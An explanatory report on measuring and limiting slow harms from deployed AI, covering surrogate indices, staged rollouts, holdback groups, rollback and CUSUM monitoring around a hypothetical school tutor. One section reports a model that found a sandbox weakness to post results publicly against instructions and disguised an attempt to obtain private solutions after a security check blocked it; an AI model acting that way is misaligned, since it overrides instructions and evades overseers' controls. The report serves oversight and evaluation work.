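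The index requires a fair comparison between people who get the change and people who do not. Random assignment normally provides one, but assignment is no longer random if teachers volunteer their keenest classes for the new tutor. Pupils on different versions may also share answers, which makes the groups more alike, so the effect is understated.

The early measures must also capture every route from the change to the outcome. Athey and colleagues use online advertisements as an example. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often bought the product. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone want the product, so an index based on clicks would predict too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error. An AI tutor can affect outcomes through even more routes, because it can change what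 pupils know, how much they think they know, and whether they ask a classmate for help.

Finally, the relationship between early measures and the outcome must be the same in the past data as in the new experiment. This is probably the hardest assumption to defend for AI. Learning how week-one behaviour predicts reliance at month six takes at least six months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. A new model can attract different users or change what a measure means. For example, long conversations might once have indicated that pupils were working through a problem, but with a new model they may only reflect longer replies.

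*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) presents a method for handling hidden traits, but no statistical adjustment can recover an effect that acts through an unmeasured route and does not appear in past data.

### How often short experiments mislead

Web companies have far more experience predicting long-run effects from early signals than AI evaluators do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes rarely look good in a short experiment and turn out bad later, or the reverse. Across 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The short-run value of an outcome often predicted its long-run value as well as a more elaborate index did.

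The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. YouTube reduced the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook stopped using several quality signals to rank posts for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

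A change that makes a chatbot's answers more pleasing but less useful seems closer to these exceptions than to a typical Netflix test. The 95% figure also covers only two months and concerns outcomes Netflix wants to increase, whereas heavier use of a chatbot could be a sign of harm.

Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate usually works only for the kind of experiment it was learned from, and can fail once a team starts to optimise it. For example, a company might find that people who return after seven days tend to stay, and then send everyone a notification on day seven. More people would return that day, but returning would no longer predict staying as it had before.

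The experts preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned by observing users, because active users differ from others in many hidden ways. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on observation often gave biased answers, and some got the direction of the effect wrong. But few companies have enough long experiments to learn from. Workshop participants concluded that even a few long experiments are worth running, because a company with none cannot check whether its surrogates work.

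### Separating habits from immediate effects at Google

Even a long experiment can be hard to interpret. Suppose Google shows some users more ads for three months. Their clicks change immediately because there are more ads to click on, and may then change slowly as they learn to ignore ads. The immediate effect is often much larger and varies with the season and with other changes to the site, so it can hide the slower effect.

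Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it practically impossible to remove these variations with a statistical model. Instead, they showed both groups the same advertisements at the end of the treatment, so any remaining difference in behaviour came from what users had learned during the previous months.

This method can't measure users' learning until the treatment ends. To track the learning as it happened, the researchers each day chose a new group from users who normally saw the old version and showed them the new version for that day only. This group saw the same kind of pages as the long-term group, so a difference in clicks between the two showed the effect of months of exposure.

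*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that users became more or less likely to click on advertisements depending on how relevant earlier ones had been and how good the pages behind them were. Their willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve.

In 2011 Google gave more weight to users' satisfaction after a click when deciding which advertisements to show. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers report that this was good for users and the business. A short test might have favoured more advertisements. Each study took about three months, so the evidence base was small.

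Such curves help show how much a short test misses. Participants in the 2026 workshop reported that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a 7-day test would show about 15% of the final effect and a 28-day test about 48%. Reliance on a chatbot may develop at a different speed, but the tutor's developer could use Google's design to measure that speed.

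### A worked example: higher approval, then more reliance

The numbers in this example are invented. The developer randomly assigns 4,000 pupils to the existing version of the tutor and 4,000 to a new version that gives fuller answers. The slow outcome is reliance at month six, defined as the share of pupils who leave most of a worksheet blank when they have to work without the tutor. The table shows the results after one week.

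| Early measure | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that pupils rate as helpful | 70% | 78% | +8 points |
| Problems on which pupils ask for the full answer before trying a step | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Average mark on a quiz without the tutor | 65% | 64% | −1 point |

The developer also has last year's records, from pupils who all used the old version. In those records, each extra point of approval was associated with a 0.2-point lower risk of reliance, because keen pupils both liked the tutor and did their own work. An index based on approval alone therefore predicts that the new version will reduce reliance by 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 points.

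With all three measures in the index, the weights are −0.05 for approval, +0.5 for full-answer requests and −1.0 for quiz marks. The predicted change in reliance is now

(8 × −0.05) + (6 × 0.5) + (−1 × −1.0) = −0.4 + 3.0 + 1.0 = +3.6 points

At month six, 10% of pupils on the old version are reliant and 15% on the new one, an increase of 5 points. The approval ratings pointed in the wrong direction because pupils now approved of the tutor for doing their work. The full index pointed in the right direction but underestimated the increase by 1.4 points. If last year's weights still apply, that shortfall is an effect of the new version that the week-one measures did not capture, so Prentice's condition did not fully hold.

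Most of the warning came from the requests for full answers, which the developer could have counted from its logs. The quiz added some warning, but only because the trial was large. If marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference in mean marks is about 0.3 points with 4,000 pupils in each group. With 250 in each group it is about 1.3 points, so a one-point drop would be hard to tell from chance.

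As a further check, based on Google's design, the developer could move a random 500 pupils from each group to the old version for week seven. If those who had used the new version still ask for the full answer on 24% of problems, compared with 20% for the others, the 4-point gap comes from a habit they formed with the new version. The developer should leave these pupils out of the month-six comparison, because the switch interrupts their use of the new version.

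### Early signs of reliance and skill loss

Real evidence for early signs of reliance is much weaker than in the invented example. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in which some participants had to use a chatbot for emotional and social purposes. During the experiment, those participants became more attached to the chatbot, but dependency did not measurably rise in either group.

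People's reasons for using AI at the end of the experiment predicted problematic use a year later. Those who had used it at least partly for company or escape scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use. What people used AI for at follow-up, especially managing their feelings, accounted for more of this link than how often they used it. A developer that tracks only hours of use could therefore miss an important sign of later problems.

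But Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, so some participants may already have had the problem when they gave their reasons. The measures also overlap, because the original scale for problematic use asks about turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale, so the study provides little evidence about severe cases.

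The study also does not show that these reasons are a valid surrogate. They may identify the people most at risk without showing whether a new version of a chatbot will increase that risk. The same limitation applies to initial trust in a chatbot. In the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start later depended on it more, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026). A developer could use such traits to decide whom to watch closely, but judging a product change requires a measure that responds to the change.

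In the follow-up by Suh and colleagues, the two original groups did not differ detectably after a year, even though one had become more attached during the five weeks. The increased attachment may not have led to a lasting effect, or the sample may have been too small to detect one.

A more promising candidate compares how much people like a chatbot with how much they want to use it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. A relationship-seeking version of the AI produced about one more case of this pattern for every 23 people than a relationship-avoiding version. The pattern responds to product design, and approval ratings alone would miss it. Researchers still need to show that changes in this early sign predict changes in lasting dependence before it can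 be treated as a validated surrogate.

The later outcome is also hard to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that current scales of AI dependence did not match how dependent young adults said they were. An early measure validated against one scale might therefore fail against another.

Immediate improvements in performance with AI can hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement, according to a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues, cited by Suh and colleagues. Performance with the AI is therefore a poor surrogate for skill without it. How people use the AI may be a better surrogate, since some ways of using a coding assistant were associated with low quiz scores in Anthropic's trial. Until a longer study has tracked these patterns of use, regular tests without the AI are safer.

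### Early signs of agent failure

Agents usually succeed or fail within hours, so researchers can check early signs of failure much faster than signs of reliance. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models to state their confidence at each step of long research tasks. Confidence at the last step separated failures from successes fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals tested averaged more than 0.60. The agents often changed course (in 87% of runs on one benchmark), so their confidence halfway through often concerned an approach they later abandoned.

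Other researchers have reported much better early warnings. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted failure from a model's internal activations after the first round of interaction, and used the predictions to stop runs early and save compute. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such results can look better than they are. Suppose an agent solves one task in nine of ten runs and another in only one of ten. A predictor that rates every run of the harder task as high risk and every run of the easier task as low risk gets an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs without using any information from the runs themselves, but it cannot tell which attempts at either task will fail.

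When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model, early warnings, including those based on the model's internal activations, scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early would save resources only if the warnings scored about 0.84 to 0.93. They scored higher later in a run and for weaker agents.

Predicting which tasks are hard is still useful, because an organisation can give those tasks to people or allow the agent more attempts, but it does not show whether a particular run is going well. For research tasks, Li and colleagues got better results by letting the agent finish and retrying if its final confidence was low than by intervening midway. This approach works when a failed run wastes only time and money, but an agent that can delete files may delete the wrong ones before it reports low confidence.

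## Releasing in stages and keeping a way back

For most slow harms, early signals don't settle whether a system will cause them, so some of the evidence has to come from people using it. A staged release limits the damage while that evidence comes in. Suppose the tutor gives a dangerous answer in 1 of 1,000 conversations, and the district takes two weeks to notice and switch it off. If 500 pupils each have three conversations a week, the tutor gives about three dangerous answers in that time, compared with about 120 if all 20,000 pupils use it at the same rate.

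Staging helps most with faults that take days or weeks to notice, because if the district noticed every dangerous answer at once, it would end the trial after the first one, whatever the size of the group. If a harm takes nine months to appear, staging helps only if some pupils start nine months before the rest, which few release schedules allow.

### A schedule for the tutor

The table gives one possible schedule for the school year. The district should write down the stopping rules before the first pupil logs in, because staff who have spent months preparing a release may find reasons to excuse a bad result.

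| Stage | Start when | Stop if | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff and 50 teachers, for two weeks | The developer has tested for dangerous abilities, and a named person reads the logs daily | The tutor acts outside its permissions once | The tutor has no frequent technical faults |
| 500 pupils, for four weeks | The district has practised switching back to the old version | The tutor gives one dangerous answer or 12 wrong solutions | Fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 2,000 conversations |
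| 2,000 pupils, then 8,000, for four weeks each, then all but the holdback group | The previous step ended without an unresolved stop | The tutor gives one dangerous answer, or clearly more wrong solutions than the old version | Fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 42,000 conversations by the end of the 8,000-pupil step |
| 1,000 pupils on the old version until June | The district has drawn this group at random in September | Pupils on the new version fall clearly behind on monthly quizzes without the tutor | The new version causes no large loss of learning compared with the old one |

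The bounds come from the rule of three and treat conversations as independent. If conversations with the same pupil have a correlation of 0.5, the bound for the 500 pupils weakens from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 310.

A stop here means a pause to investigate. A tutor that gives a dangerous answer only once in 100,000 conversations would still have a 72% chance of being paused at least once by the end of the 8,000-pupil step.

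For ordinary mistakes, the district needs a threshold. Suppose the old version gives a wrong solution in 1 of 1,000 conversations. The 500 pupils have 6,000 conversations in four weeks, so the district would expect six wrong solutions if the new version is just as good. If the threshold is 12, such a version would reach it by chance about 2% of the time. A version with three times the error rate would reach it about 95% of the time, but one with double the rate would do so only 54% of the time. The larger groups are partly meant to catch such moderate declines.

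The speed of the rollout matters too. If the district started with 500 pupils and doubled the number every week, 16,000 would be using the tutor by the sixth week. They would have had 94,500 conversations, almost enough to match the slower schedule's bound on dangerous answers. But they would have used the tutor for only two weeks on average, and only the first 500 would have used it for all six. Under the slower schedule, 2,000 pupils would have used it for at least eight weeks by the end of the 8,000-pupil step.

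### The risks of internal use

The first people to use a new model are usually its developer's own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. This stage helps find technical faults, because staff give the model long and demanding work and can describe problems in detail, but it provides weak evidence of how an AI tutor affects a struggling twelve-year-old.

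Internal use has its own risks, even when few people are involved. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists three: outsiders may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and an AI agent may pursue goals nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research. METR therefore wants developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before internal use becomes widespread.

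Stix and colleagues would also require tests for scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's. They recommend levels of access based on need and two internal bodies to supervise use. They expect companies to keep a growing number of advanced systems for internal use, possibly for as long as the systems are in service. If a system is never released, a review tied to public release would never happen.

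The post *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues from public materials that companies leave most internal use of their models unmonitored, even when the models write security-critical code. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described monitoring their own internal use, so the criticism does not apply equally to every company, but outsiders have little way to check how much of that use they monitor.

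### How OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited, monitored internal use of a model revealed behaviour that the company's tests had missed. The model could work alone on hard problems for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new one often kept trying. In one task, OpenAI told it to post its results only in an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on the public site. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and disguised the attempt when a security check blocked it. Safeguards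 that check one action at a time can miss such behaviour, because each step may look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it, and gave users better ways to inspect the model's work. Then it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

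The replay is modest evidence for the safeguards because OpenAI had designed them in response to these same failures. A good result shows that they work on known problems, but not how they would do on new ones. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. OpenAI did not publish how many sessions it monitored after restoring access, so outsiders cannot use the weeks without observed failures to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

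A longer wait before internal use would probably not have helped if OpenAI had spent it running the same tests. The problem showed up during long, realistic work while someone was watching.

The pause came too late to keep the method private. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it. Six later record entries cited the method, including one submitted by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The release did little obvious harm because the method was for training a small language model in fewer steps, but a leaked security flaw could have done a lot. The conditions for starting internal use therefore have to cover what the system can reach as well as how many people may use it.

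### Utah's prescribing pilot

In a Utah pilot, doctors supervise an AI prescriber less closely as the number of patients grows. Nolla Health's app issues first prescriptions for acne to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the app prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

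If the doctor finds no unsafe prescription for the first 100 patients, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. If there are still none after 500 patients, the bound falls to about 0.6%, or to 0.5% if the second stage's 500 patients are in addition to the first 100. A system that makes an unsafe choice for 1 patient in 200 would still have an 8% chance of getting through 500 patients without one. These figures assume that the doctor notices every unsafe prescription. If the doctor misses half of them, the bounds double.

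The pilot also needs a definition of failure. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of seeing 100 patients without a disagreement would be only about 2%. Many disagreements are presumably harmless differences of opinion, so someone has to decide in advance which ones count as failures and how many would stop the pilot.

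The weekly samples could miss a new fault for months. Suppose the app issues 200 prescriptions a week, the doctor checks 20 of them, and an update makes 1 prescription in 100 unsafe. The doctor would need 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of catching an unsafe prescription, and by then about 30 patients would have received one. The number of patients could also grow quickly, because the app costs from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

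Even a perfect record in these reviews would not rule out slower harms. A doctor can judge on the day whether a cream is appropriate given the patient's photographs and answers, but not whether it will irritate the skin after three months or whether the condition will turn out not to be acne. A patient who joins in August 2027 will be in the pilot for two months at most. To find these harms, the company would have to contact patients again months after their first prescription.

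The limits on what the system can do probably protect patients more than the first 500 reviews can. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not cover severe acne. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company cannot change its safety protocol without the state's written consent, and it cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

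An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, used larger groups. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. A clean record for all 1,250 would give a bound of 0.24%. The state's Medical Licensing Board nevertheless urged Utah to shut the pilot down. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Doctronic defended its safeguards and the continued involvement of doctors, and state officials replied that they vet each safety plan thoroughly.

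Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in several such pilots, human review becomes occasional after the first cases. The objection is strongest for rare and slow harms. A few hundred good prescriptions justify checking a smaller share for common mistakes, but they don't justify reducing patient follow-up.

### Holdback groups

The stages so far compare the new version with a fixed standard or with its predecessor's past record. These comparisons are not enough to detect a gradual loss of mathematical skill, because marks also change with the season, the syllabus and the teacher. A holdback group stays on the old version for the same year, so the district can separate the new version's effect from everything else. Facebook needed a long comparison of this kind to find that dropping its quality signals reduced activity.

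The group kept on the old version does not have to be very large. Suppose 10% of those pupils leave most of a worksheet blank when they work without the tutor. With 1,000 pupils held back and 19,000 on the new version, the district would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 2.7 percentage points. For the same chance of detection, the increase would have to be about 6 points with 200 pupils held back, or about 1.5 points with 4,000.

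Those figures assume that pupils do not influence one another. But classmates share answers, so the district should hold back whole classes, perhaps 40 classes of 25. Pupils in the same class tend to resemble each other, however. With a correlation of 0.1 within classes, the 1,000 pupils would provide about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the smallest increase the district could reliably detect would rise to about 5 points.

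With frequent updates, the June results will show the combined effect of several versions. A district can still use them to decide whether to keep accepting updates, but not to identify which version caused a problem. The district could start a new holdback group with each major update, but it would then have to run more old versions at once.

A holdback group also cannot reveal a harm that the old and new versions share. If both make pupils equally dependent, the two groups will look the same. Only a comparison with pupils who have no AI tutor would show the effect.

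Pupils in the group may miss improvements for a year. The district should give them every urgent safety fix, such as a better response to pupils in distress, and end the comparison early if the new version proves clearly better for them. It should also tell families about the arrangement.

### The dispute over waiting periods

Several proposals in 2026 would set a minimum wait before a developer may use a new model for certain purposes. One by annawang would delay internal deployment, initially by ten days. Anthropic has adopted a narrower rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve later ones, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

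Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Amodei's proposed speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days, far longer than Anthropic's own, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI*. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

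According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, proposed a much longer delay in July 2026. It wants to slow research so that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, does not arrive until 2040. Unlike a waiting period, which delays one use of a finished model, this plan would slow development itself.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back a model's public release while using it inside the company can do harm. If an AI that automates the company's research has the wrong goals, it may pass them on to its successors, and a review before public release could come too late to correct them. Meanwhile, the public sees only older models, so people outside the company have less chance to understand what AI can do and respond. Outside safety researchers also have weaker models to study and use in their work.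 At the time of the post, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos internally for four months without a public release.

The post concedes that delaying public release probably reduces catastrophic misuse in the short term, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. It also accepts that public release can help competitors speed up their own AI research, which may be the biggest drawback of releasing. It tentatively recommends delaying public release only if development and internal use slow down too. For models that can automate AI research, or nearly can, it favors public release before companies use them for that research.

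Amodei's proposal partly addresses this objection because its wait applies to the internal use that the post describes as most dangerous. But Constantin reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting harmful requests improve. If that pause lasts much longer than 14 days, the gap between what Anthropic's staff and the public can use will grow.

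Evaluators can learn about slower harms from a longer wait if people use the model in less risky work during that time. If nobody uses it, evaluators learn only what their tests show. If harms have exponential onset with a mean latency of 180 days, 28% of the eventual harms would appear during a 60-day wait, and most would still not have appeared after 90 days.

Waiting can also put a company behind its competitors. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal minimum wait would delay every company it covers equally, so none of them would fall behind the others.

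### Rolling back

Every stopping rule depends on the organisation being able to return to the previous version. For the tutor, this means keeping the old version, its standing instructions and its filters in working order, and keeping a copy of any data the new version changes. If the new version saves notes about pupils in a format the old one cannot read, switching back could leave the tutor without those notes.

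The district should practise switching back to the old version with a few classes before the first large group starts. If all 20,000 pupils are using a tutor that fails in 1 of 1,000 conversations, each day of delay in switching back means about nine more dangerous answers. The holdback group also makes switching back easier, because it keeps the old version running all year.

The old version may have serious faults too. Anthropic's simulation after the AISI incident suggests that going back from Claude Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5 would have led to more harmful actions. Then it may be better to switch off one feature, limit what the system can reach, or stop the service for a while. The district could, for example, turn off web search and leave the rest of the tutor running.

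A developer can also go back to an earlier point in training. Anthropic has described a plan to rewind fine-tuning as far as necessary when signs of misalignment appear, then try again using what it has learned. This can remove the cause of a fault, but it takes longer than switching versions, so users need something safe to use in the meantime.

People may depend on a version that a developer wants to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. Businesses may have built software around how one version behaves, and pupils may be halfway through a project in the tutor. Advance notice and a period of overlap reduce this problem for planned changes. For an urgent rollback, the organisation needs a fallback it has already tested, such as a teacher on call for pupils who lose access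 the night before an exam.

Some effects remain after the system is removed. Pupils keep the habits they formed, and code that an agent wrote stays in the school's software until someone replaces it. A rollback plan should therefore include a record of which version produced which work, so that staff can find and check that work.

METR points out that when a model runs only on its developer's own computers, ending access also ends the risks from that use. A thief could still copy the trained model, however. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download them, run them privately and train the safeguards away. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people delete the old one. Staged release of such a model therefore has to happen before publication, while the developer still controls access. Harms that take longer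 than those stages to appear will emerge when nobody can withdraw the model.

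## Monitoring the system after release

A rollback plan is useful only if someone notices that the system is doing harm. After release, developers have to detect that harm through monitoring, which usually relies on a small sample of use and a grader that makes mistakes.

### Setting up the routine

For the AI tutor, monitoring has seven steps:

1. For each harm in the register, choose a signal that would change if the harm occurred.
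2. Before launch, record the signal's normal level and the exposure behind it, for example 5 failures in 50,000 replies.
3. After launch, draw a random sample of use on a fixed schedule.
4. Grade the sample with the same instructions as the baseline.
5. Test whether the rate has changed.
6. If it has, find out whether the cause lies in the system, its users or the grader.
7. Fix, restrict or roll back the system, and update the register.

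The district has to define what counts as a failure before launch, just as it has to give the September mathematics test before pupils start using the tutor. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that it was fair by another standard, since its scores were equally accurate across groups. Because there was no agreed standard, the same data supported both conclusions.

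### NIST's six categories of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough survey of the field. It comes from CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and is also known as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers, and sorts the findings into six categories. The table applies these categories to the tutor, with signals and timings chosen for illustration.

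| Category | What it covers | A signal for the tutor | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Wrong solutions in a random sample | Daily, and after every update |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure | Errors by server type and app version | Continuously |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Requests for a full answer before the pupil has tried a step | Weekly |
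| Security | Attacks and misuse | Successful attempts to get around the filters | Daily |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and policies | Pupil data kept for longer than the rules allow | Every term |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Exam results compared with the holdback group | Yearly |

NIST AI 800-4 does not recommend a monitoring schedule. Workshop participants asked how often to monitor and whether new evaluations should follow a calendar or respond to particular events. Rao and colleagues list both as open questions. A reasonable rule is to base the timing on how fast the harm develops and how much damage could occur between checks. An update can break the tutor within an hour, so staff should rerun their fixed set of questions immediately after each one. Loss of skill takes months, so testing for it every day would mostly measure noise.

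Participants were also unsure how to set a baseline and how far a measure should move before someone acts. Some harms require long-term tracking and extra logging. Correct answers to check the system against are often late, expensive or unavailable. The tutor's developer can automatically check an equation, but not whether an explanation helped a pupil. Two teachers could independently grade a small sample of explanations, and the district could compare their grades with the pupils' later quiz marks.

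Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. Rao and colleagues collected experts' views but did not test any methods, so their work is better evidence of which problems practitioners face than of how to solve them.

### Detecting a change in the failure rate

Suppose the tutor's developer, which serves many districts, grades 50,000 random replies a day. It expects 5 failures a day and wants to know quickly if the average rises to 10. A single day with 10 failures is weak evidence of a rise, because a system that still averages 5 will have 10 or more about once a month. The developer could instead act only when a day has at least 14 failures, which would happen by chance about once in four years. But it would then take an average of seven days to detect that the rate had doubled.

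A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is faster because it combines the evidence from several days. Each day, the developer adds the number of failures to a running total and subtracts a reference value k. The total never goes below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + failures − k)

Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard formula for k. If λ₀ is the normal daily average and λ₁ is the average to detect, then

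k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀) = (10 − 5) / ln(2) ≈ 7.2

The developer raises an alarm when the total reaches 10. Suppose the tutor has 4, 6, 9 and 5 failures on four normal days, then 11, 8, 12 and 9 on the four days after a faulty update. The total is 0, 0, 1.8 and 0 on the normal days, then 3.8, 4.6, 9.4 and 11.2, so the alarm comes on the fourth day after the update. The total was last zero on the day before the update, which helps the developer work out when the problem began.

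With the alarm level set at 10, false alarms come on average no more than once in about 1,000 days. Each point on this chart adds ln(2), or 0.693, to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the counts are at the higher rate and at the normal one. Ten points add 6.93. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) shows that the average time to a false alarm is at least e raised to this power, and e^6.93 is about 1,000.

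After the rate doubles, the total rises by an average of 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 a day, so it takes about 4 days to reach 10. Flynn and Yoo give an upper bound on the average delay, which for these numbers is just under 6 days. If the developer knows both rates exactly, no other method with the same frequency of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay.

With a tenth of the sample, the developer would expect 0.5 failures a day and look for a rise to 1. The reference value would be 0.72 and the total would rise by 0.28 a day, so detection would take about 36 days. If the tutor gives a million replies a day, the doubled rate causes 100 extra failures a day, so about 400 would occur before the alarm with the full sample and 3,600 with the smaller one. The developer has to weigh that difference against the cost of grading the larger sample.

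The chart is much slower to detect smaller changes. It would take about a month to detect a rise from 5 failures a day to 7, and around half a year to detect a rise to 6. For harms that build up gradually, the developer should run a second chart with a lower reference value.

### When the normal rate is uncertain

A developer rarely knows the normal failure rate exactly. If it estimated 5 failures a day from two weeks of records, the true average could plausibly be 6. The chart would then raise a false alarm roughly once every six months.

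Heidema and colleagues simulated charts that used estimated rates. In every setting they tried, the average time between false alarms had a 40% to 60% chance of being shorter than intended. Collecting more records helped less when events were rare. With an average of 0.1 events per period, the time between false alarms still varied widely between charts after 1,000 periods of records.

One solution is to raise the alarm level enough to allow for uncertainty in the baseline. In a test on past reports of chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes, among international travellers, a version that also used expert knowledge of the disease detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. However, a higher alarm level slows detection, so it is worth collecting a long baseline where possible.

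The normal rate can also vary with the difficulty of the task, just as surgeons have worse results with sicker patients. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a chart for hospitals that weights each patient's outcome according to p, the expected risk of a bad outcome. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds, a bad outcome adds ln(2/(1 + p)) to the total and a good one subtracts ln(1 + p). For the tutor, a wrong solution would add 0.68 on an easy problem with a 1% risk and 0.43 on a hard problem with a 30% risk. With these weights, a week of difficult exam preparation would be less likely to set off a false alarm.

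### Errors by the grader

When failures are rare, most of an automated grader's alarms can be false, as with the detector for users at risk. Suppose 100,000 replies contain 10 failures, and the grader has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of failures) and 99.9% specificity (it passes 99.9% of good replies). It flags 9 of the 10 failures but also about 100 of the 99,990 good replies, so only about 8% of its alarms (9 of 109) are correct.

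These mistakes also slow down the CUSUM chart. In the daily sample of 50,000, the grader would normally flag about 54 replies, 50 of them wrongly. If the true failure rate doubled, the number of flags would rise only to about 59. A chart based on these flags, with the same limit on false alarms, would take about 38 days to detect the doubling instead of 4. The grader's errors would delay detection as much as cutting the sample by nine-tenths.

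People can recover most of that time by checking the flagged replies, about 55 a day in this case. After they remove the false alarms, the count doubles from 4.5 to 9, and detection takes about 4 days again. Missed failures have little effect on the chart as long as the grader always misses about the same share.

That share can change when a new model writes in a different style. If specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, the number of false flags would double even if the tutor were just as safe. The developer should therefore have people regrade a small sample from each new version, including some known failures. It should also run the grader on a fixed set of old replies to check that the grader has not changed.

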